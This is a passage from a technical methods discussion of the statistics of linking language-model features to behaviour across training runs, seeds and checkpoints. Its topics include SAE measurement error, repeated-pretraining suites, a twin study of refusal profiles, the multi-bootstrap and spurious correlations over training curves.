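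*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can score higher on similarity measures by chance. For two unrelated random representations with 1,000 equally variable dimensions, measured on 1,000 inputs, CKA is about 0.5, and it rises with the number of dimensions. Deeper models also have more pairs of layers to compare, so the highest score among those pairs tends to be higher by chance. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling how inputs were matched between models and recalculating the scores. After the correction, the convergence in global measures such as CKA largely disappeared, but models still agreed on which inputs were close neighbours. Chance has little effect on this agreement, since with ten neighbours and 1,000 inputs the expected overlap is 1%.

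*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues for separating the relations between inputs from the exact distances between them. *From Plato to Aristotle* objects that the correction by Gröger and colleagues can remove a trend when researchers take the highest score over all layers. For the LLaMA-1 models, the correction changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. With a fixed middle or final layer, the trend in corrected CKA for language models kept its sign, so global convergence is still possible.

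Complete convergence would make subspaces and neighbourhoods easier to compare between models, but researchers doing cross-run studies would still have to choose which directions within them to use as columns. Two SAEs trained on the same copy of Llama 3 8B share only 30% of their latents, even though the representation is identical.

### How measurement error weakens correlations

Suppose each recorded feature value is the true value plus a random error unrelated to anything else. The *reliability* of the measurement is the share of its variance across runs that comes from the true values. Random errors leave the covariance between feature and behaviour unchanged on average but increase the variance of both, so

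observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of feature × reliability of behaviour)

In the table's example, the true correlation is 0.7 and the behaviour has a reliability of 0.9. The last two columns show roughly how many independent runs a study needs for an 80% chance of detecting the association after a Bonferroni correction at the 5% level.

| Feature reliability | Observed correlation | Runs for one test | Runs for 2.1 million tests |
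|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.66 | 15 | 70 |
| 0.50 | 0.47 | 35 | 160 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 70 | 350 |

Wrong matches are even more damaging. If a column contains the right latent in a share s of the runs and an unrelated latent with the same average and variance in the rest, the correlation is multiplied by s. With s = 0.3 and behaviour measured without error, a true correlation of 0.7 falls to 0.21, and a single test needs about 175 runs to detect it.

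Researchers can estimate reliability by measuring every model with two SAE seeds and correlating the two sets of feature values across runs. They can then estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed correlation by the square root in the formula. This correction does not make the evidence stronger, because the uncertainty grows by the same factor.

Comparing fine-tunes within a lineage makes random error more serious. Suppose a feature has a total variance of 1 and a reliability of 0.9, and 80% of its true variance lies between lineages. Within lineages, the true variance is 0.18 and the error variance is still 0.10, so the reliability falls to 0.18/0.28, or 0.64. A correlation that weakens after correction for lineage may therefore have been partly real.

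### Dictionaries that fit some lineages better

The formula does not apply if the error depends on lineage. Suppose a researcher trains an SAE on base model A and applies it to fine-tunes of both A and another base model, B. The true feature value is 0.50 in all of the fine-tunes, but the SAE fits B's less well and gives only 0.40 for them. If A's fine-tunes misbehave more, the feature will appear associated with misbehaviour.

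Genotyping chips can cause the same problem. Designers choose the SNPs on a chip with particular populations in mind. In people whose ancestors came from elsewhere, those SNPs may represent nearby variants less well, and variants common only in their population may be missing from the chip. Apparent genetic differences between the groups can then come partly from the chip.

Pruning experiments by Borobia and colleagues show how a dictionary can lose accuracy when the model changes. They applied the SAE that Google DeepMind had trained on the original Gemma 2 2B to pruned versions of the model. The SAE left 27% of the variance unexplained in the original model. Removing the smallest 30% of weights raised this to 37% and reduced the average number of active latents from 89 to 53. Removing half the weights with a gentler method, which also considers how strongly each weight's input is active,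 raised the unexplained variance to 37% as well, but increased the number of active latents to 112. The error can therefore raise or lower feature values. Some of the pruned models were much worse at predicting text, so ordinary fine-tuning may cause smaller errors.

Giving each lineage its own indicator column removes an error that shifts all of that lineage's values equally, but not one that stretches or compresses them. Researchers can check for such errors by reporting the reconstruction error for every model and testing whether it is related to the behaviour. They can also train the dictionary on equal amounts of data from every lineage. A more direct test is to repeat the analysis with a dictionary trained on B. If the difference between the lineages came from the first dictionary's poor fit to B, it should shrink or reverse.

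## Experiments that repeat pretraining with new seeds

Researchers can avoid most of the problems of shared lineage by pretraining every model separately. If only the pretraining seed varies, differences in data, architecture or settings cannot explain why one run has more of a feature or misbehaves more often than another. Because the seed is arbitrary, the runs differ only by chance, and each one counts as independent evidence. A feature and a behaviour can still be associated without one causing the other, since a single chance event during training may change both.

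### Costs and available suites

Repeated pretraining takes a lot of compute. Chang and colleagues needed about 745 hours of H200 GPU time to pretrain a one-billion-parameter model, compared with about 30 hours for a fine-tune and 2 hours to generate and label its answers. An extra base model takes as much GPU time as about 25 extra fine-tunes. Their study used 75 base models that another group had already released. Pretraining those models at the same rate would have taken about 56,000 GPU-hours, roughly five times what the whole study used. Chang and colleagues also cite a project that used about 15,000 hours of A100 GPU time for each of ten runs with seven-billion-parameter models.

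Most researchers therefore rely on released model suites. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) repeated BERT's pretraining 25 times. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine runs to the existing one at each of five Pythia sizes. *DataDecide* (2025), which supplied the base models for Chang and colleagues, compares 25 pretraining datasets.

| Suite | Model sizes | Independent runs | Checkpoints |
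|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs | BERT-Base | 25 | 28 extra for each of five runs |
| PolyPythias | 14 to 410 million parameters | 10 per size | 154 per run |
| DataDecide | 4 million to 1 billion parameters | 3 per dataset and size | more than 30,000 in total |

Each suite has details that can affect a comparison. In PolyPythias, a new seed changes the content of the training sequences as well as their order, because the software shuffles the documents before packing them into sequences. In DataDecide, the last released checkpoints of the 750-million-parameter models come from about 41% of the way through training, according to *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026). A researcher who compared the last checkpoint at every size would mistake the effect of this shorter training for an effect of size.

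DataDecide's 75 largest runs also differ in their pretraining data, which can confound an association just as lineage can. Subtracting each dataset's three-run average from both the feature and behaviour values leaves 50 independent differences. A correlation of about 0.28 would then be significant at the 0.05 level in a single test, but it would have to reach about 0.62 with a Bonferroni correction for 32,768 SAE latents.

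### Lessons from thousands of small networks

Before these suites existed, researchers had searched large populations of networks for internal properties that predict *generalisation*, meaning how well a network does on new data. In 2019 Jiang and co-workers trained more than 10,000 image classifiers and computed over 40 measures for each. One was *sharpness*, which is how much the training error rises when the weights change slightly. They tested how well each measure predicted the difference between a network's accuracy on its training data and on new data.

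They compared the ranking of the networks by each measure with their ranking by the outcome, using Kendall's coefficient:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

The networks differed in their *hyperparameters*, settings such as depth, width and learning rate, which can affect both rankings. Suppose deeper networks have larger weights and, for some other reason, generalise worse. Large weights will then predict poor generalisation across all the networks, even if weight size is unrelated to generalisation among networks of the same depth. Jiang and co-workers therefore also compared networks that differed in only one hyperparameter and averaged the resulting coefficients. Several measures suggested by theory predicted generalisation poorly, while some based on sharpness predicted it well.

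In 2020 Dziugaite and co-workers objected that such averages hide failures. A measure that orders 95% of pairs correctly in nine settings but only 5% in a tenth still averages 86%, although it is almost always wrong in the tenth. A measure that explains generalisation should work in every setting, so they proposed judging measures by their worst results. None of the measures they examined was reliable in every setting.

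If training runs differ in even one hyperparameter, that hyperparameter could affect both the measure and the outcome. Varying only the seed rules out this explanation. A researcher with several datasets or architectures can compute the association across seeds within each one and report the weakest result along with the average.

### A twin study of 150 models

Chang and colleagues repeated pretraining to measure how much a model's behaviour depends on its particular run. They call a pretraining dataset, with its filtering and mixing choices, a *data recipe*. They pretrained three base models on each of 25 recipes and fine-tuned each base model twice. This produced 150 fine-tuned models in 75 pairs, and the two models in a pair share a recipe and a pretraining run.

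Every model answered 3,212 prompts 20 times each, and a classifier labelled each answer as a refusal or not. A model's *refusal profile* is its list of refusal rates, one for each prompt. The correlation between two profiles shows whether the models refuse the same prompts, regardless of how often they refuse overall. The middle column of the table gives the average correlations, corrected for the noise from sampling only 20 answers per prompt.

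| What the two models share | All prompts | After subtracting general effects |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run and recipe | 0.984 | 0.946 |
| Recipe only | 0.811 | 0.421 |
| Neither | 0.779 | 0.365 |

Sharing a pretraining run raises the correlation by 0.173, more than five times as much as sharing a recipe does. The order was the same in all 25 recipes. The correlation was at least 0.966 between models from the same pretraining run and at most 0.857 between models from separate runs of one recipe.

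The correlation of 0.811 makes separate runs look more alike than they are. Nearly all models refuse certain prompts and hardly any refuse certain others, so even unrelated models have similar profiles. The last column corrects for this on 1,212 prompts that combine 300 requests with 91 ways of wording them. For each model, Chang and colleagues estimated the effect of each request and each wording and subtracted both, leaving the model's response to particular combinations of request and wording. Twins still agreed closely on these responses, but separate runs of one recipe agreed much less.

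The profiles are also distinctive enough to identify a run. Given the profile of one fine-tune, Chang and colleagues looked for its twin among models from all 75 runs and found it every time. With only fifty random prompts, they found the twin in 98% of attempts. When they tried to identify the recipe of a base model they had not used as a reference, they succeeded for only 24 of 50 fine-tunes. A predictor could therefore succeed by recognising the run, which is another reason to keep twins together when splitting models into selection and test sets.

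### Repeating a run with the same seed

Twins share both a pretraining seed and the resulting weights. Two reruns of one base model's pretraining with the same seed separate the effect of the seed from that of the weights. After safety training, models from the original run and the reruns had an average correlation of 0.844 with one another. For the same recipe, the correlation was 0.814 between models with different seeds and 0.985 between twins, so repeating the seed raised the correlation by only about 18% of the difference between those two values.

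Small differences in GPU arithmetic had changed the weights by the first training step. By the end of training, the same-seed reruns' weights were about 94% as far from the original's as those of a run with a different seed. Twins are therefore nearly identical because they share trained weights. A researcher cannot reproduce a run by reusing its seed, at least with ordinary training software.

Two partial reruns shared either the initial weights or the data order of an existing run. The correlation was 0.822 for pairs with the same initial weights, 0.822 for pairs with the same data order, and 0.823 for pairs with neither. The 95% interval for each difference was only about 0.008 either way, but these intervals describe uncertainty about the choice of prompts. When Chang and colleagues left out one base model at a time instead, the standard errors of the differences were between 0.04 and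 0.06. With just four base models in the comparison, a moderate effect of initial weights or data order is still possible.

The twin result held in several further checks. The gap between twins and separate runs was 0.204 for models with 150 million parameters and 0.211 for those with 300 million. Replacing the safety data with other public data barely changed it. Classifier errors were a more serious concern, because the classifier labelled 53% of answers as non-refusals, while the true figure estimated from human labels was about 28%. Twins often give nearly the same answer, so the classifier could repeat an error on both and make them look too similar. On four models that the researchers labelled by hand, the gap was 0.156, with an interval from 0.036 to 0.294, compared with 0.203 from the classifier on the same answers. The gap is therefore unlikely to be a product of the classifier,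 although its size is uncertain.

All the models had at most one billion parameters and came from one family, and the fine-tuning seed changed only the order of the safety examples. Under these conditions, changing the fine-tuning seed barely alters a model's refusal profile, while repeating pretraining with a new seed produces a distinct one. Fine-tunes on different data could differ much more than fine-tunes with different seeds.

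### Why the choice of behaviour matters

The recipe matters more for how often a model refuses than for which prompts it refuses. Chang and colleagues attributed 49% of the variance in the average refusal rate to the recipe, 32% to the base model within its recipe and 19% to the fine-tuning seed. With only 25 recipes, these shares are imprecise, and the interval for the recipe runs from 12% to 70%. The shares also depend on the prompts and the classifier. The first row of the table differs slightly from these figures because the table uses rates that are not corrected for classifier errors.

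| Behaviour | Recipe | Base model | Fine-tuning seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of jailbreak prompts | 51% | 31% | 18% |
| The same, with a second classifier | 23% | 49% | 28% |
| Refusal of plainly harmful requests | 62% | 29% | 9% |
| Refusal of harmless requests | 12% | 72% | 16% |

These figures determine how many models a study needs. The average refusal rate of jailbreak prompts had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points between base models of one recipe and 2.1 points between fine-tunes of one base model. The standard error of a recipe's estimated average is then given by

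(standard error)² = 2.7² / B + 2.1² / (B × F)

where B is the number of base models and F the number of fine-tunes of each. One base model with four fine-tunes gives an error of 2.9 points, whereas two base models with one fine-tune each give 2.4. An error of 1 point requires 12 base models with one fine-tune each. With fewer than eight base models, no number of fine-tunes would be enough. The recipes themselves differed by a standard deviation of only 3.5 points, so comparing two recipes through one model each gave the wrong order 23% of the time, judged against the average of all six models per recipe.

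The share of variation that comes from fine-tuning differs between behaviours. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) measured human-like cognitive biases in models fine-tuned on the same instructions with three seeds. Some biases were consistent across seeds, but others were near zero with one seed and much higher with another. Averaging over seeds revealed a stable pattern. Chang and colleagues also cite work on BERT in which a new fine-tuning seed changed predictions more than a new pretraining seed did. Researchers therefore can't assume that fine-tunes of one base model behave almost identically without measuring the behaviour in question.

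Models with similar average scores can also give different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues found that Pythia models of one size usually had similar accuracy across pretraining seeds but agreed only moderately on individual answers, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa was higher, about 0.7, near step 1,000, when the models had barely begun to answer better than chance. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the models initially chose the same wrong answers by default. Agreement between runs is therefore weak evidence that they have learned the same thing.

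Agreement between runs also depends on model size and on the words being predicted. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that different runs assign to the next word. The runs first became more similar and then diverged. Larger models later converged again, but smaller ones never did. Frequent words and function words such as "the" converged more reliably than rare words and content words. Studies of small models may therefore overstate how much larger ones vary between seeds, at least for next-word prediction.

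An intervention can have a stable effect on one behaviour and an unstable effect on another. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether training a model on artificial bracket sequences before ordinary text helps. Over three seeds, the gain in average benchmark score was 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. On a test of grammar, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, and the untreated models differed by 1.6 points. One seed would have been enough to find the gain in average score, but not to determine whether the method helps or harms grammar.

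### The multi-bootstrap

A study with several seeds has two sources of chance variation, because it uses a sample of possible runs and a sample of possible test questions. Sellam and colleagues developed the *multi-bootstrap* to account for both. It starts from a table with one row per run and one column per test question, and proceeds as follows:

1. Draw as many runs as the study has, at random and with replacement, so some may appear twice and others not at all.
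2. Draw as many questions as the test has in the same way, and use them for all the drawn runs.
3. Compute the score of each drawn run on the drawn questions, and average the scores.
4. Repeat these steps, for example 1,000 times. The spread of the averages estimates the uncertainty of the original result.

If each base model has several fine-tunes, the researcher averages over them, so additional fine-tunes do not count as additional runs. For an average score in a large study, the method estimates approximately

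variance of the result = variance between runs / number of runs + variance between questions / number of questions

A longer test reduces only the second term, so it cannot make up for having few runs.

To test an intervention, the researcher calculates the difference between treated and untreated models in each repetition. If every treated model started from one of the untreated ones, the comparison is *paired*, and the researcher uses the same draw of runs for both groups. If the groups come from separate pretraining runs, the researcher draws runs separately for each group but uses the same questions for both. When the predicted difference is positive, the p-value is the share of repetitions in which the difference is negative.

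Sellam and colleagues studied gender bias in BERT models pretrained with 25 different seeds. They measured how strongly each model's association of pronouns with 60 occupations correlated with the actual share of women and men in those jobs. The correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 across seeds, although accuracy on the same task hardly varied. They then continued training each model on text with the gendered pronouns swapped. Comparing each model before and after this training, they found that average bias fell from 0.423 to 0.261 (p = 0.001). With a single seed, the result would have depended heavily on which model they used.

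They also pretrained 25 new models on the swapped text from the beginning, and compared them with the models that had received it only at the end. The average bias was lower again, but the strength of the evidence depended on what they resampled:

| Resampled | Difference in bias | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Runs only | −0.070 | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | −0.067 | 0.053 |
| Both | −0.064 | 0.132 |

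The full analysis shows that the apparent improvement could easily be due to the particular runs and occupations studied. A researcher who treated the 60 occupations as fixed would have reported a clear improvement.

A researcher could apply the method to an association between a feature and a behaviour by drawing runs and prompts, recalculating each run's feature and behaviour values from the drawn prompts, and correlating those values across the drawn runs. Sellam and colleagues proved that the method works for averages in large samples and conjectured that it extends to many other statistics. It is unreliable with very few runs because many draws repeat the same run. With three runs, one draw in nine consists of a single run repeated three times. When Chang and colleagues resampled three base models, 117 of 1,000 draws contained no pair of different models to compare.

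### Relating a mechanism to behaviour run by run

Chang and colleagues also examined whether runs that refuse different prompts differ internally. For each model, they computed a *refusal direction*, the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Interfering with this direction changed refusal rates in all 12 models they tested, so the direction plays a causal part in refusal.

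The directions of twins had an average cosine similarity of 0.947, while those of separate runs were almost perpendicular, at −0.021, as expected for models without common axes. A direction from another run had almost no effect on refusal when used unchanged, but after a rotation that aligned the two models' activations, it had on average 90% of the effect of the model's own direction. Separate runs thus seem to have mechanisms with a similar function, although for some models the alignment depended heavily on formatting tokens that all the prompts shared.

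To connect the direction with behaviour, Chang and colleagues measured how far each prompt moved a model's activations along it. They then took two runs of the same recipe and calculated the differences in this value and in refusal rate for every prompt. If the mechanism explains why the runs disagree, the run with the higher value on a prompt should refuse it more often.

The result depended on where in the model they took the measurement. They initially used the same layer and token position for all models. A search over every layer and position in the first 12 models then suggested a better location, with correlations of about 0.6. They registered this choice before testing it on 72 pairs of runs from the 24 other recipes. At the new location, the correlation was 0.575, compared with 0.306 at the original one, and ranged from 0.44 to 0.70 across recipes. The search cannot have inflated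 this result, because these runs played no part in the choice. However, the correlation compares prompts within pairs of runs, so it does not show that runs with a higher average value refuse more overall.

They then tested the relationship by setting one model's value along its own refusal direction, on each prompt, to another run's value for that prompt, after putting both on a common scale. This closed about 49% of the gap between the usual similarity of separate runs' refusal profiles and the similarity of twins' profiles. Using values from the wrong prompts made the profiles less similar. The refusal direction therefore appears to account for about half of the difference in refusal between runs. The experiment covered 12 combinations of models, but these came from only three pretraining runs of one recipe, so the figure may not hold for other runs or recipes.

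Van der Wal and colleagues related statistics of the weights to final accuracy. They used a hidden Markov model to assign each checkpoint to one of five states, then counted each run's checkpoints in each state. For the ten runs of the 410-million-parameter model, a regression on these counts explained 99% of the variance in accuracy. For smaller models, the figure ranged from 3% to 75%.

Such percentages are easy to reach with ten runs. The five counts add up to a fixed total, so only four can vary freely, and four predictors unrelated to accuracy would explain 44% of the variance on average. The 99% is well above that, but it comes almost entirely from two runs. Van der Wal and colleagues list a regression value for each seed: −2.80 for seed 4, −0.57 for seed 3, and between 0.29 and 0.49 for the other eight. Both outlying runs had spikes in their training loss.

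The association may be real, but it mostly reflects two failed runs. It also required data from at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, so it would give little early warning. States defined on models with 31, 70 and 160 million parameters explained 96% to 97% of the variance in the larger models. These results are not three replications, because every regression was fitted to the same ten outcomes, including the same two failures.

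### When runs fall into two groups

Averages and correlations can mislead when runs fall into two separate groups. Chang and colleagues found such a split in a second internal measure, the *harm direction*, which they computed in the same way as the refusal direction but from activations at the last token of each request. In 71 of the 75 runs, the identity of that token explained 97% to 99% of the variance in prompts' values along the direction. In the other four, it explained 3% to 5%.

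The result in most runs probably arose because 84% of the harmful example requests ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones. A direction could therefore separate the two sets by how the requests ended and have little to do with harm. Chang and colleagues do not know what the direction represents in the other four runs.

The four unusual runs belonged to four different recipes. In each of these recipes, the two ordinary runs had a correlation of 0.99 with each other on this measure, but correlations of only 0.13 to 0.18 with the unusual run. The average for the three pairs was about 0.43, which is far from all three correlations. A plot of every run or pair would show the split.

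A small study would probably miss the unusual runs. If they make up about 5% of all runs, as here, the chance of seeing none is 85% with three runs and 58% with ten. A study would need 55 runs for a 95% chance of including at least one.

When runs fall into two groups, the size of the smaller group also limits what a test of association can establish. In the Pythia example, two of the ten runs failed. There are 45 ways to choose two runs out of ten, so even if a feature perfectly separates the failed runs from the others, an exact permutation test cannot give a p-value below 2/45, or 0.044. An ordinary regression could give a much smaller p-value because the failures were so extreme, but it would still be based on only two failed runs.

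## Correlations over the checkpoints of a run

The ten Pythia runs of each size provide only ten final outcomes, but each run also has 154 checkpoints. Researchers often correlate a feature with a behaviour over the checkpoints of one run. However, most measurable quantities in a model rise or fall as it learns, so most pairs of them correlate strongly whether or not they are connected.

### Two unrelated rising curves

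Suppose a feature and a behaviour both rise steadily over 150 checkpoints, with independent errors e and f:

feature at checkpoint t = a × t + e(t)

behaviour at checkpoint t = b × t + f(t)

The covariance of the two curves is a × b × var(t), since the errors are unrelated to time and to each other. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1% of the total rise, the correlation is 0.999. *Differencing* replaces each value with its change since the previous checkpoint:

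change in feature = a + e(t) − e(t − 1)

The rise is now a constant, which cannot correlate with anything, so the correlation between the changes is zero apart from chance.

The statistician Udny Yule described such "nonsense correlations" in 1926. One of his examples, which the blog post *Nonsense! Correlations!* (2014) reproduces, compares the death rate in England with a statistic on marriages from 1866 to 1911. Both fell over the period, and their correlation was 0.95.

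Nonsense correlations can arise even without a steady trend. In a *random walk*, each value is the previous one plus an independent random step, so a chance rise lasts until later steps undo it. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, simulated 100 pairs of independent random walks with 50 values each and regressed one walk in each pair on the other. The t statistic should have been between −2 and 2 in about 95 pairs. *A Companion to Theoretical Econometrics* reports that this happened in only 23 pairs, and that the statistic's absolute value was larger than 7 in 19 pairs.

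Saving more checkpoints does not solve this problem. Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks*, cite a standard deviation of about 0.49 for the correlation between two long random walks, and it does not shrink as the walks get longer. Correlations computed from about five independent observations vary as much. Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks*, show that using ranks does not help either. With 2,000 values per walk, the usual rank tests at the 5% level gave a significant result for about 94% of independent pairs. A valid test at that level would require a Spearman rank correlation of about 0.81. Ordinary permutation tests also fail, because a shuffled random walk is no longer a random walk.

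The table shows how well two remedies work for three kinds of unrelated curves with 150 checkpoints. Each figure is the root mean square correlation over many repetitions. In an ordinary test at the 0.05 level, a correlation above 0.16 counts as significant.

| Shape of both curves | Original values | Straight line removed | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise with 1% errors | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
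| Random walk | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| Fast rise that levels off, with 1% errors | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.25 |

At every checkpoint, each curve in the last row covers about 3% of the remaining distance to its final level. Removing a linear trend hardly helps because both curves bend the same way. Differencing leaves a correlation because both curves change most at the beginning.

Different language models go through similar changes at similar points in training. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examined 1,418 checkpoints and found that every model's predictions first came to resemble overall word frequencies, then the frequencies of longer and longer word sequences. For models of three architectures trained on the same text, word probabilities correlated at 0.93 or more from step 80 onwards. A feature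 from one run could therefore correlate with a behaviour from another run, even though it cannot have affected that behaviour.

Raw correlations are still common in research on training. In *Model-Centric Diagnostics*, Wu and Summa (2026) followed 25 image classifiers and reported an average correlation of −0.845 between accuracy and the size of the gradient in the final layer. The gradient may be useful for choosing a checkpoint, which is what they want it for. But as training proceeds, gradients tend to shrink and accuracy to rise, so the correlation does not show any connection beyond these two trends.

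### How many observations 150 checkpoints contain

*Autocorrelation* is the correlation of a series with its own earlier values. Suppose each curve varies around a fixed level and has a correlation of φ₁ or φ₂ between neighbouring checkpoints, fading steadily over longer gaps. For a test of the correlation between them, n checkpoints are then worth roughly

effective number = n × (1 − φ₁φ₂) / (1 + φ₁φ₂)

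With 150 checkpoints and φ equal to 0.5 for both curves, the effective number is 90. It falls to 16 when φ is 0.9 and to 8 when φ is 0.95. The formula is an approximation for long series, and *Exact and asymptotic distribution theory for the empirical correlation* (2023) derives exact results for short ones.

Because the formula multiplies the two autocorrelations, a smooth behaviour curve does not increase the variance of the correlation if the feature varies independently from one checkpoint to the next. In *Nonsense associations in Markov random fields with pairwise dependence*, Bhattacharya, Mukherjee and Ogburn (2024) likewise found settings in which dependence within the data left the variance of a measured association unchanged or even reduced it. Smoothing both curves before correlating them increases the variance, because it raises both autocorrelations.

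Economists check regression residuals for autocorrelation. Granger and Newbold warned of regressions that combine a close fit with a very low Durbin–Watson statistic. This statistic is near 2 for independent residuals and near 0 for strongly autocorrelated ones. McCallum, in *Is the Spurious Regression Problem Spurious?*, argues that a careful researcher would notice the autocorrelation and correct for it. In his simulations of several typical cases, the corrected tests had error rates very close to the intended ones.

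*On spurious regressions with trending variables* (2016) compares such a correction with simple detrending on two of Yule's series. With a linear trend added to the regression, the false relationship was still significant at the 1% level. After a correction for autocorrelated errors, the t statistic was only 0.15. The correction assumes the errors follow the chosen pattern, and it does not remove the effect of a shared timetable like the one in the last row of the table.

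### Counting runs and removing trends

A researcher with several runs can compute the correlation within each run and then count runs instead of checkpoints. *Why Does Train–Validation Separation Emerge?* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) did this for 90 fine-tuning runs. The behaviour was the gap between a model's accuracy on its training data and on new data. The feature measured how differently individual training examples act on the weights. For each of 128 fixed examples, the researchers computed the gradient with respect to selected weights, took the absolute values and scaled them to sum to 1. They then averaged the squared distances of the 128 resulting vectors from their mean.

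| Analysis | Average correlation | Runs with a positive correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Original values | 0.841 | 90 of 90 |
| Linear time trend removed | 0.772 | 89 of 90 |
| Quadratic time trend removed | 0.468 | 82 of 90 |
| Logarithmic time trend removed | 0.435 | 79 of 90 |
| Changes over one epoch | 0.587 | 85 of 90 |

An epoch is one pass through the training data. Counting runs instead of checkpoints keeps the thousands of checkpoints from inflating the sample size, but it does not remove a shared trend. Two unrelated quantities that rise in every run would also correlate positively in all 90 runs, so the first row is weak evidence. The later rows are better evidence. The stricter corrections remove between a third and a half of the original correlation, but what remains is positive in most runs.

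In one case from the same paper, detrending removed the whole association. Across 15 runs on artificial data, the feature's correlation with the gap in loss between training and new data averaged 0.830 and was positive in every run. Removing a linear trend lowered the average to −0.145, with positive correlations in six runs.

Every detrending method assumes a particular shape for the shared trend. If the shape is too simple, some of the false correlation remains, as with the curves that level off. If it is too flexible, detrending can remove a real effect, because a feature that gradually causes a behaviour also produces two smooth curves. Reporting results under several trends, as Li and colleagues do, at least shows how much the answer depends on this choice.

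With repeated runs of one setup, a researcher can also estimate the effect of the shared trend by pairing the feature curve from one run with the behaviour curve from another. If the feature and the behaviour are linked within runs, curves from the same run should correlate more strongly than curves from different runs. Li and colleagues have five runs for every combination of model and task. Five feature curves can be matched with five behaviour curves in 120 ways, so a permutation test of a single combination could reach a p-value as low as 1/120, or about 0.008. Unlike shuffling checkpoints, re-pairing runs keeps each curve intact.

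The 90 runs cover six tasks but start from only three pretrained models, so the sample size for conclusions about other pretrained models is three.

### Correlating changes in a single run

Differencing works only if the feature and the behaviour change in the same interval. If the feature affects behaviour only many checkpoints later, their changes will show no correlation. Differencing also magnifies measurement error, since each change contains the errors of two checkpoints. Over short intervals with little real change, those errors can hide a true association.

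Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, applied differencing to 148 checkpoints of Pythia-1B. Singular learning theory studies how a network's loss changes as its weights move away from their trained values. Ji and colleagues measured this for each of the model's 144 components (its attention heads and the larger blocks between them) on a task that requires closing brackets correctly. Their feature was the *Fisher trace*, which is large if small changes to a component's weights change the model's predictions a lot. They compared it with the component's causal effect, which is how much the predictions changed when they switched the component off.

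For the median component, the rank correlation between the Fisher trace and the component's effect across checkpoints was 0.59. It fell to 0.15 after adjustment for training step, overall loss and the size of the weights. With the same adjustments, the correlation between changes from one checkpoint to the next was 0.51. The Fisher trace is therefore a poor guide to whether a component's effect is high or low for a given stage of training, but the two tend to move together over short intervals.

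To estimate the uncertainty, Ji and colleagues used a *block bootstrap*, which resamples blocks of 16 consecutive checkpoints instead of single ones to preserve the autocorrelation within each block. The method assumes that checkpoints in different blocks are nearly independent and that the series behaves similarly throughout. The 95% interval was above zero for 88% of components, but the intervals are imprecise because 148 checkpoints contain only about nine blocks.

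A comparison with mismatched curves showed that much of the association was common to the whole model. Changes in a component's Fisher trace correlated at 0.50 with changes in the median causal effect of all components, almost as strongly as with changes in its own effect. The correlation with changes in the effect of another component chosen at random was 0.26. For 82% of components, the correlation was still stronger with the component's own effect than with these mismatched effects.

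Another measure, the *gain Fisher*, was much more specific. It measures how sensitive the predictions are to slightly scaling a component's output up or down. Its changes correlated at 0.97 with changes in the component's own effect and at 0.12 with changes in the median effect. The high correlation is unsurprising, though, because switching a component off means scaling its output to zero, so the gain Fisher and the component's own effect are closely related by definition.

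Ji and colleagues repeated the main analysis for 33 components on new bracket strings and again got a correlation of 0.55. The correlation is therefore not an accident of the test inputs, but all 144 components come from a single run.

### Predicting a held-out seed

A result from one run is more convincing if it predicts what happens in a run with a different seed. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, tried this with a score meant to identify in advance the checkpoints at which a model is sensitive to small changes in its weights. They took checkpoints of a 77-million-parameter model, changed the weights by about one part in 100,000, and continued training the changed and unchanged copies on the same data. After 200 steps, the difference between the two copies' weight updates was 96% as large as the updates themselves when training continued from checkpoint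 2,000, and 4% as large when it continued from checkpoint 4,000.

Over ten checkpoints, the score had a correlation of 0.640 with the final difference between updates. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step and follows a fixed schedule, had a correlation of 0.984 with the same difference. The schedule could therefore explain much of the score's correlation. The score also had a correlation of 0.731 with the speed at which the copies drifted apart, and this fell only to 0.692 after controlling for learning rate and update size.

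That partial correlation is large, but with ten checkpoints and two control variables it has only six degrees of freedom, and its p-value was 0.057. Even if the checkpoints were independent, the 95% interval would run from about −0.02 to 0.94. Liu and colleagues also left out each checkpoint in turn and predicted it from the other nine. Adding the score to simpler measures reduced the error by 14.5%, with an interval from −3.3% to 30.7%. This test is too easy, because the checkpoints before and after the missing one share most of its history.

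They then used three training seeds, predicting each from the other two. The baseline had more simple measures than before, and the outcomes were slightly different.

| Outcome | Reduction in error from adding the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Early growth of the difference | −4.1% | 0.25 |
| Final difference in weights | −3.4% | 0.75 |
| Final difference in updates | 4.0% | 0.50 |
| Disagreement on predicted words | 6.3% | 0.50 |

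Negative figures mean the score made the predictions worse. Liu and colleagues conclude that the score has no consistent advantage over the simple measures. The test could not have established such an advantage, because flipping the signs of only three results cannot give a p-value below 0.25.

### Induction heads and in-context learning

The best-known argument from timing concerns *in-context learning*, a model's ability to use earlier text in its input to improve later predictions. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) proposed that this ability comes mainly from induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it. The heads formed during the same short period early in training in which in-context learning improved sharply.

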